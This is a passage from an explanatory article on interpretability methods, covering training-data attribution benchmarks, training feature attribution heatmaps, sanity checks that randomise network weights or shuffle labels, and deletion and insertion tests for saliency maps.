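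*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests more methods on tasks developers care about: choosing good training data, finding unsafe examples, and tracing a fact to the text the model learned it from. It includes baselines that don't estimate influence, such as BM25, which ranks texts by shared words.

| Task and measure | Model size | Best baseline | Best attribution method |
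|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data, average accuracy (random choice: 49.8%) | 1 billion | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Choosing fine-tuning data, accuracy on a broad exam (random choice: 60.2%) | 8 billion | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Finding unsafe examples, ranking score | 8 billion | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| The same, with safe refusals added | 8 billion | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Tracing altered facts, proportion of evidence in the top 50 | 8 billion | 0.625 | 0.626 |

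For pretraining data, the best baseline was a classifier that rates how educational a document is. It used about 1.07 times the computation of training on randomly chosen data, compared with 11 times for gradient similarity. The differences in that row are all under one percentage point, so even the best method improved the model only slightly.

To test the search for unsafe text, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples with 10,000 harmless ones. A method scores 1 if it ranks every unsafe example above every harmless one. They then added examples in which the model refuses a dangerous request. These look like unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. The attribution methods flagged many of them, and the score for representation similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.59. The score for Wildguard, a classifier built to recognise harmful text, barely changed. A developer who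 deleted the brightest examples on such a heatmap could therefore remove the refusals that made the model safe.

The test of facts removed the advantage of word matching by replacing names in the training text with wrong ones, for example Google for Microsoft. Attribution methods did better on this test than on the others. Gradient similarity clearly beat BM25, which found 31% of the evidence, but it led representation similarity by only 0.001 on the largest model. Jiao and colleagues also retrained models and report that factual predictions changed the most when they removed the examples that attribution methods had identified. This is better evidence of influence than retrieving the right text. They didn't test EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model because it didn't scale to that size in their setup.

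### Differentiating through training

Poor results on language models could mean that influence functions measure the wrong thing, or that researchers have been computing them badly. Two studies from 2025 at least partly support the second explanation.

The derivation above assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the formula can still be correct. They start from the training steps and calculate how a small change in an example's weight changes the final parameters. If training converges to a local minimum and some other conditions hold, this effect approaches the influence function plus a part along directions in which the loss is flat. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the flat part hardly mattered, and the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. This makes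 it less surprising that influence functions sometimes work on neural networks, but the proof covers the exact formula, not approximations such as EK-FAC.

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the exact slope of the final test loss with respect to every training example's weight, for one particular training run. With the initial parameters and the order of the data fixed, training is one long calculation from those weights to the loss, so software can work backwards through it from the last training step to the first. This is the same idea as working backwards through a network to get a slope for every pixel.

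MAGIC's scores were tested by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing predicted and measured losses. On a network trained on small photographs, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Its predicted losses were close to the measured ones in value as well as in rank order. Part of the gap between methods may come from the task, because TRAK estimates average behaviour over training runs and this test used one specific run. Even so, the results show that adding up one score per example can predict the effects of small removals very well in a deep network.

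Accuracy falls as more data is removed, and is noticeably lower at 20%. Even an exact slope only approximates the effect of removing data, so for the 6 in the example of the mean it would again predict a change of −1. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the heatmap can't show the influence of data used in those steps.

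MAGIC can explain only a limited number of answers because each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single photograph, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But their total computation stays roughly the same as test examples are added, whereas MAGIC's grows with each one. Explaining one answer from a large chatbot would take several times as much computation as pretraining it, which is far too much.

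MAGIC is suited to measuring how an example affected a specific model that a company has already trained. A publisher who wants to know whether new models would generally give the same answer without its books needs an average over many training runs. Heatmaps made with these two approaches can differ even if both are exact.

### Finding text that supports an answer

Some tools search the training data for text that supports an answer, without estimating what would happen if that text were removed. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how well such searches work when the right source is known. They created 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about fictional people, places and things, and continued training nine language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on them. They then asked the models questions about the articles and searched for the article behind each response.

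The training text also included paraphrases of every article, which counted as correct sources, and decoys on the same subject with the key facts deleted or changed. For plain questions, the best of 11 ordinary search methods put a correct source in its top ten 55.7% of the time. A network trained to match responses with sources did so 77.2% of the time. When the questions were indirect and shared fewer words with the article, the figures fell to 12.0% and 17.7%. The averages across all five ways of asking were 37.3% and 52.2%.

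These are good results for corroborative attribution, because the decoys lower the score of a method that only matches the subject. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier state that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive claim about cause. They didn't retrain the models without the sources or compare their method with influence functions. Because the models had also seen paraphrases of each article, removing the top-ranked article might leave the answer unchanged.

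OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, shows passages in a model's training data that match its response word for word. A match proves the words were in the training data, but the model may have learned the fact from another page, or the match may be a common phrase. If the model learned the moon's diameter from a page that gives it in miles, a search for "3,475 kilometers" won't find that page.

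## Can a heatmap show which part of a training example mattered?

An input heatmap doesn't show where the model learned its answer. A ranking of training examples can put an astronomy page first for a question about the moon, but the page may have 2,000 words, and the ranking doesn't show which of them mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) shows an input heatmap and a ranking of training passages side by side for one output of Steerling, a language model. The heatmap shades words in the prompt, but the ranking shows each training passage only as a number that leads to the source document, so readers have to work out what the passage and the output have in common.

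Training feature attribution makes a heatmap of a training example. It applies an input-heatmap method to the example's influence score for one particular output, so each pixel or word gets a score for how much it affects that influence.

### From an influence score to a coloured image

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, developed a version for image classifiers. It takes a training image and a test image and works in four steps:

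1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters for each image, g_train and g_test.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two gradients, S = (g_test · g_train) / (|g_test| × |g_train|). It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If S is positive, a small training step on the training image would also lower the loss on the test image.
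3. Keep the model and the test image fixed, and compute the slope of S with respect to every pixel of the training image.
4. Repeat this for noisy copies of the training image and average the slopes, as in SmoothGrad.

Koh and Liang had already computed how sensitive an influence score is to each pixel of a training image in 2017, but they used the results to find small changes to training images that would cause a model to make mistakes.

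Bacha and George also tried influence functions in step 2. These often returned outliers, while cosine similarity returned images that looked like the test image. Bacha and George treat this as a reason to prefer cosine similarity, which also takes less computation. But resemblance tests whether the selected images look plausible as an explanation, and influential images needn't resemble the test image.

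### A regression with one informative example

To show what a correct answer would look like, Bacha and George use ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂. Every training example has x₂ = 0 except one, the point (0, c) with the label c, so only that example carries information about x₂. For the test input (0, t), the model predicts

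prediction = t × c² / (c² + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With c = 2, λ = 1 and t = 5, the prediction is 4, slightly below the true answer of 5.

This prediction splits exactly into contributions from each feature of each training example:

contribution of feature k in example i = yᵢ × xᵢₖ × (A x_test)ₖ

Here A is the inverse of XᵀX + λI, and X is the table of training inputs. With these numbers, A x_test is (0, 1), so the second feature of the informative example contributes 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, and every other contribution is 0. The result is right, because without that example the weight on x₂ would be 0 and the prediction would fall from 4 to 0.

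However, this calculation uses neither the cosine nor a slope, so it is weak evidence about the method for images. Without smoothing, that method produces a blank map for the same example. The loss gradients for (0, 2) and (0, 5) point in the same direction, so their cosine is at its maximum of 1, where every slope is zero. A training image identical to the test image, with the same label, would also have a blank map. Gradient heatmaps have the same saturation problem. Noise moves the copies away from the maximum, so a smoothed map needn't be blank.

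### Tests on photographs

Bacha and George fine-tuned the image classifier ResNet-18 on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They averaged each map over 50 noisy copies. In the examples they show, the maps of the most influential training images highlight the same kind of object that appears in the test image. This makes the maps plausible, but a map that just marked the main object would look just as plausible.

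Bacha and George also chose a training photograph that contained both a person and a dog. The map highlighted the person for a test image labelled "person" and the dog for one labelled "dog". A map that only traced edges or marked the most striking object would have stayed the same. Bacha and George show one other example, with a cat and a person, but don't report how often the maps change in this way.

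Their numerical check takes only one extra training step, although they describe it as masking training images and retraining. They trained a small network on 90% of a standard set of small photographs and held back the rest. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 held-back images with the highest cosine similarity. They kept some of the pixels in each, replaced the others with the dataset's average, took one training step on the result, and measured the change in the test loss.

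| Pixels kept | Change in loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Keeping the highest-scoring pixels lowered the loss more than keeping random ones, and the difference was statistically clear when up to 60% of pixels were kept. The maps therefore contain some information about which pixels help. But keeping the top 10% worked better than keeping the top 20% or 50%, so the effect of a masked image isn't just the sum of its pixels' effects. Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat, since they leave scattered dots. The model had never trained on the held-back images, so the check measures what it would learn next, while a user usually wants to know what produced its present behaviour.

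### Finding a cause that is missing from the input

If the cosine is negative, another step on that training image would raise the test loss. The model had classified a photograph of a sheep as a dog, and the two most harmful training images were a dalmatian and a picture of a dog with a sheep. The map highlighted the dog in the second picture. This is a sensible explanation of the mistake, though Bacha and George didn't retrain the model without those images to confirm it.

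They then planted a shortcut by adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, leaving images of cows unchanged, and trained a model to tell the two apart. The model often classified sheep without the square as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such test image mostly highlighted the sheep, since the image had no square to highlight. The training feature attribution map highlighted the square in the most influential training image.

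This experiment shows the clearest advantage over an input heatmap. If a model has learned to detect pneumonia from a hospital's metal mark, its mistakes at another hospital may be caused by the mark's absence, and an input heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the image. The evidence is also better than for the sheep and the dog, because Bacha and George planted the square and knew what the map should show.

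In a larger version, they added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, training a new network for each of 17 proportions. They then tested the networks on ships with the same patch. As the proportion rose, the networks classified fewer of these ships correctly, and a larger share of the brightest pixels in the most harmful training images fell inside the patch. This is consistent with the networks relying more on the patch, but the share may have risen partly because more of the training images had a patch to highlight. They used only five test images for each proportion.

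### Highlighted words in training texts

Researchers had combined the two kinds of attribution for text several years earlier. *Pair the Dots* (2020) picks a high-scoring word from an input heatmap and uses influence functions to estimate how changing a training example would change that word's score. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) instead highlights the words in a training text that most affect that text's influence, to help researchers find shortcuts in training data.

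One shortcut was the rating, such as "8/10", that some film reviews contain. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced each rating with its opposite, a classifier changed its prediction for 34% of the test reviews. They then checked whether each method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10.

The other shortcut was in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes just because the sentences share words. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, so an input heatmap couldn't distinguish shared words from others. The training pairs contained unshared words, and a method succeeded if the word it ranked highest was a shared one.

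| Method | Found the rating | Found a shared word |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient, test text only | 64% | – |
| Integrated Gradients, test text only | 78% | – |
| Similarity + gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity + Integrated Gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Relative influence + gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence + Integrated Gradients | 78% | 39.5% |

Similarity compares the model's internal representations of two texts, and relative influence is an influence function adjusted so that unusual examples don't dominate. How well the combined methods worked depended heavily on the pairing. Relative influence with gradients was nearly perfect on ratings but found a shared word only 37.9% of the time, and one combination did worse on ratings than either input heatmap. A user looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't know which pairing to choose.

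Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found previously unreported shortcuts. In a classifier for offensive tweets, their method returned words and symbols such as "white", "is" and "!". Hiding "white" changed the prediction in 33.3% of the tweets containing it, and hiding "!" did so in 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. These ablations confirm that the model relied on the words in its input, but not that it learned to do so from the highlighted training texts.

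In a small study, nine graduate students looked for shortcuts that the researchers had planted in film reviews. They identified 3.7% of the shortcuts with a ranking of training examples, 31.6% with an input heatmap and 47.0% with highlighted training examples. They could also test their guesses on the model, and did so most often when using the highlighted examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the method's biggest limitation is that it needs test examples on which the shortcut matters. Without such examples, someone may never see the problem.

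### Token-level maps for large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, also made heatmaps of the training passages that they had scored with EK-FAC. They didn't need a second attribution method, because the loss gradient for a passage is already a sum of parts rₜ, one for each token position. The influence of the passage splits in the same way:

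influence of passage = sum over tokens t of g_query · H⁻¹rₜ

Here g_query is the gradient of the loss on the response being explained, and H is an approximation of the Hessian. The token scores add up to the passage's estimated influence, but each score is hard to interpret as that token's influence. A language model learns from predicting the next token, so the highlight can appear one token early. If a passage about "President George Washington" is influential because the model learned to predict "George", the map highlights "President". Each part rₜ also depends on the tokens before and after it, since attention carries information between positions.

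For the prompt "Water is composed of" and the response "hydrogen and oxygen", the heatmap of the top training passage highlighted the word "of". Grosse and colleagues tried two other scores. One estimates the effect of erasing a token from the text the model reads, and it was highest for "water". The other estimates the effect of erasing a token from the predictions the model learns to make, and it was highest for "hydrogen". They used the simpler, original maps for most examples and recommend them for finding the relevant part of a passage, but learned little from whether a single token's score was positive or negative.

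Grosse and colleagues also found that passages whose influence came from just a few tokens often looked irrelevant. To measure this concentration, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values. The ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence, 0.71 if two share it equally and 0.58 if three do. They usually left out passages with a ratio above 2/3. This filter makes their examples look more sensible, but it may not make them more faithful, because they don't know whether the passages left out reflect errors in the calculation or real influence.

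Kreer and colleagues' sampling method produces more detailed maps by scoring every training token against every token of the response. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, high scores linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals to words, such as "3" and "three". But when they added up the scores over a whole response, neither their method nor EK-FAC gave high ranks to passages that a person could easily connect to the response, though they searched only 400 passages.

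### Errors from both methods

A training feature attribution map can be wrong because the ranking put an unimportant example near the top or because the colouring highlighted the wrong part of an important one. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and selected test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Then they checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly.

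For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training sentences had the same grammatical pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one of them. Such a sentence may still have helped the model, but highlighting "Paris" in it doesn't show where the model learned that Paris is the capital of France. Highlighting could be useful for grammatical patterns, because many of the top sentences that lacked the exact pattern contained a related one. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and a good map would highlight "his".

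Gradient similarity, which is close to Bacha and George's score, was consistently the weakest of the three methods. In the tests on facts, about 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the length of the gradients, as cosine similarity also does, because the division gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

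The colours can also hide how little an example mattered. If each map is scaled to its own maximum, the strongest phrase in a passage with little influence looks as important as the strongest phrase in the only source of a fact. Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare for the responses they examined. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the passage would make the response about 10% more probable. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes the influence as diffuse, with no single passage accounting for much of a typical sentence.

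The sign of an example's influence can be uncertain too. Kreer and colleagues found that EK-FAC and their own method gave opposite results on whether photographs of oranges helped or harmed a model's recognition of a lemon. They suggest both may be right, since oranges could help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. EK-FAC also sometimes gave different results when it was repeated on a language model with the same settings. A second colouring step can't correct a wrong sign or an unstable ranking.

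In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) try to improve the ranking by replacing the single test example with a direction inside the model that represents a concept. Their reason is that scores for single examples can favour similar sentence structure over similar meaning. In tests on unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning, their method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions with much less computation.

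Some methods colour regions of training images without computing an influence score. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares patches of a generated image with patches of training images and doesn't use the model. Two models that trained on the same photographs and generated the same image would therefore get identical maps, even if only one had relied on the highlighted patch.

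## Does the heatmap depend on what the model has learned?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers destroys that knowledge, so the network can only guess. If a heatmap looks the same before and after the replacement, it doesn't depend on what the network had learned and can't explain it.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests based on this reasoning. One replaces the weights of a trained network with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. Neither test requires knowing what a correct heatmap would look like.

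Adebayo and colleagues tested a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. After they replaced all its weights with random numbers, its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the original. A doctor who found the original map convincing would have found the new one just as convincing, even though the network could no longer estimate age.

### Resetting the weights

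The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which outputs the class scores, with random numbers.
3. Compute the heatmap again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large network that classifies everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, and reset it in 17 stages. They also tested two small networks, one with convolutions and one without, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). They got similar results when they reset each layer on its own and left the others as trained.

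They measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations of the pixel scores, one keeping the signs and one using absolute values. For the photographs they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two images, and a measure of whether edges in the two maps run in the same directions. To check the measures, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four results were within 0.002 of zero.

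Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, failed because their maps didn't change however much of the network was random. Grad-CAM's result depends on the similarity measure, though, because by SSIM its maps of the photographs stayed about as similar to the original maps as those of the two methods that failed.

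The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed a recognisable bird after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of their absolute scores stayed high. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so pixels that had counted for the class were as likely to count against it.

### Why multiplying by the input keeps its outline

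Both of these methods multiply a slope, or an average of slopes, by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline. The weights affect the slope but not the pixel. Four pixels are enough to show the effect on gradient times input:

| Pixel value | Slope, trained | Slope, random | Score, trained | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
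| 10 | 1 | −2 | 10 | −20 |

The two sets of slopes have little in common. Yet in both maps the black pixels are blank and the brightest pixel has the largest absolute score, so the rank correlation is 1 for the absolute scores, though it is −0.33 for the signed scores. Adebayo and colleagues did the same with ImageNet photographs, multiplying each by two sets of random numbers, and the products resembled each other even when the random numbers differed drastically.

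An earlier version of their paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, used only the absolute values of the scores. In a note on that version, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, argued that the high correlations came from the analysis. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of them a score of zero for any network, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1.

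When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute scores dropped sharply after the first reset and levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same images by unrelated random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image, not the network. The sum of the scores also approached zero as the network became random, but scaling each map to its own range hides this.

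Integrated Gradients scores depend on the model's weights, but displaying only their absolute values hides most of that dependence. Sundararajan and Taly say they haven't shown that the method is trustworthy, and they concede that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. A sharp, single-colour outline of a bird shows little about what the network has learned about birds.

### The comparison with an edge detector

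An edge detector is a simple tool that marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. The most similar came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods whose heatmaps had changed least with random weights. When the researchers blacked out everything in a photograph except the edges, the Guided Backpropagation map looked much the same as before.

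Edges often follow the outline of the main object, which people expect a classifier to use. A viewer may therefore take a picture of edges as confirmation that the network detected the object.

A network can mark edges without any training. Take a row of six pixels with the values 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and a random filter that computes

left pixel − 2 × right pixel

for each pair of neighbours. The results are −3, −3, 1, −1 and −1. Only the 1 gets through the ReLU, and the network adds up the results, so its output is 1. Only the pair at the edge contributes, and the slopes for the six pixels are 0, 0, 1, −2, 0, 0. A different random filter, 2 × left − 3 × right, gives 0, 0, 2, −3, 0, 0. Both maps colour the same two pixels, and neither network has learned anything.

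Adebayo and colleagues derive the general version for a network with one layer of 3 by 3 filters. The slope at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the slope is constant there, but the pattern of active units changes at an edge. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks but don't prove it.

Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same when the network's weights changed. This is better evidence against the method than the maps' resemblance to an edge detector's output, since a network may really rely on outlines.

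### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels at random, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 8, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than chance. They then computed heatmaps of the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels.

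They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. Heatmaps that stayed the same couldn't explain anything about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for explanations of a properly trained network.

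Even faithful maps should look somewhat similar here. A network that has memorised its training images still has to tell them apart by their digits, because the background is black. The test also covered only MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so it is weaker evidence about photographs than the weight test is.

### Did the choice of images decide the result?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made a similar objection to the weight test. A random network's output may also depend mostly on the digit, because the image contains nothing else. Correct maps for the trained and random networks would then look alike, so their similarity would not be evidence against the method. They suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

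They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, half of the MNIST images were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. A third task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

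So it is too strong to say that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. However, Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps without reporting similarity scores, and they chose tasks that would bring out a difference. On ordinary photographs, which are what most people use heatmaps for, the method's maps still barely change when the network loses everything it has learned. Their argument also doesn't explain why plain gradient maps changed on the same images where Guided Backpropagation maps didn't.

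Results for images may not hold for text either. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied the weight test to an Inception network and to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying the average slope by the change in the input.

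After the model's weights were randomized, image heatmaps made without multiplying by the input were about half as similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, as those made with it, so much of the similarity came from the input. For text, heatmaps made either way lost nearly all similarity to the originals. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the token's score is a sum over that list. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, so the input leaves no visible outline.

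The contrast is partly due to the measures, since they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation instead, the score for the image maps also fell to about zero after the first reset. Comparing maps with and without the factor, as they advise, is still useful because it shows how much of a map comes from the input alone.

### Noisy maps and layers that survive

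Binder, Weber and colleagues raised two deeper problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Several of them had helped develop LRP, a method that does poorly on the weight test. They found that LRP and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients at predicting which parts of an image affect the model's output when blurred, and they wanted to know why this test disagreed with the weight test.

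One reason is noise. For a window in maps A and B, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average score in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the second factor. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

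The other reason is that resetting from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, so a faithful map has to leave that pixel blank both before and after the reset. In one photograph, the surface of a lake stayed unimportant after Binder and colleagues reset the network's upper layers. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and the strong ones are at least ten times larger. A theorem in the paper shows that if the strong signals' total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak ones contribute more is at most about 3%.

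Networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, are affected even less. Resetting one late layer in such a network left its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong. Binder and colleagues agree that a map should react to the weights, but conclude that the test can only pass or fail a method, not rank those that pass.

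### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weight test. They criticised the noise and the order of the layers in the original test, as well as its use of absolute values and its scaling of each map by that map's smallest and largest scores.

Their Smooth test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and resets the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did much worse than before, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

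Their Efficient test doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores into bins, computes the entropy of the bins, which is higher when the scores spread more evenly, and measures how much it rises when the whole network becomes random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The test expects a random network to produce a more disordered map, so it measures how much the entropy of the scores rises after the reset. If 90% of the scores are in one bin and 10% in another before the reset, the entropy is 0.325. If they spread evenly over four bins afterwards, the entropy is 1.386. The test score is the increase divided by the original entropy, or about 3.3. However, the bins ignore where the pixels are. If a bright patch moved from a dog to a cat without changing its scores, the test would give 0 even though the map had changed.

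The Efficient test ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. It also sometimes ranked random scores above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliably each test's results stayed stable under trivial disturbances and changed under serious ones. All three versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and the revised versions usually scored higher. Every heatmap method they examined gave at least somewhat different heatmaps when the model's weights were random, so even Guided Backpropagation passes if any change is enough.

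### What a pass proves

Passing the tests proves that the map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them correctly. For example, a faulty program could swap the two slopes of the earlier model f = 3a + b, scoring a as 1 and b as 3. Its map would change with new weights, so it would pass, but it ranks the features wrongly. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

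A failure can be more informative if the reset changed what the network does. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) replaced the weights in the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16 and found that the maps of a new method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps. By Binder's argument, a faithful map should keep some similarity, since the lower layers were intact. But the last layers combine visual features into class scores. If the ranking of the pixels stays the same whatever those layers do, it can't show why the network preferred one class to another.

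### Tests on transformers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now run the weight test on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them with attention. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reset the attention layers of a small transformer from the top down, and the maps deteriorated. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found low similarity after a reset, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the swapped slopes would also have passed the test.

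The choice of measure can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (July 2026) replaced all the weights of a vision transformer that has built-in heatmaps. The rank correlation of the patches between the old and new maps was negative, and the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own looks like clear evidence that the heatmap doesn't depend on the weights. Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores, because it stays high whenever all the scores are similar in size. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although they rank the patches in opposite orders.

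Some researchers have changed their measures in response to the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's findings, but it still uses rank correlation, which noise also lowers.

Another version of the test compares how much the highlighted pieces matter in a trained network and a random one. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) did this with networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the highest-scoring stop altered the decision more often in trained networks than in random ones, but only about 1.7 times as often for one design, called ATT. Part of what ATT's heatmaps show therefore comes from the network's design, not from what it learned.

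For language models, researchers have mostly applied the idea to internal features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract these features from trained and random versions of the Pythia models. Another language model described what each feature responds to, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the words that activated the feature. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

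The features themselves did differ. In random networks they tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025) found that features from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random one on most measures that use labelled concepts, though the random model scored higher on one measure. A heatmap that traces an answer back through such features can still come with sensible descriptions when the network has learned little, so researchers need to run the same analysis on a random network to find out whether the descriptions depend on training.

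## How can a heatmap be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

Randomising a network's weights can reveal that a heatmap doesn't depend on the model, but it can't show that a heatmap colours the right pixels. Nobody knows which pixels those are for a large network, so researchers remove the coloured pixels and see how the output changes, build artificial tasks with known answers, or check that the heatmap stays the same when it should.

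### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes pixels from an image in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is good, the output should fall quickly. *RISE* (2018) sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step until the image is black, then computes the area under the curve of outputs, where a lower area is better. The insertion test starts from an image with little or no information, such as a black or blurred one, and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. With a good map, the output should rise quickly, so a higher area is better.

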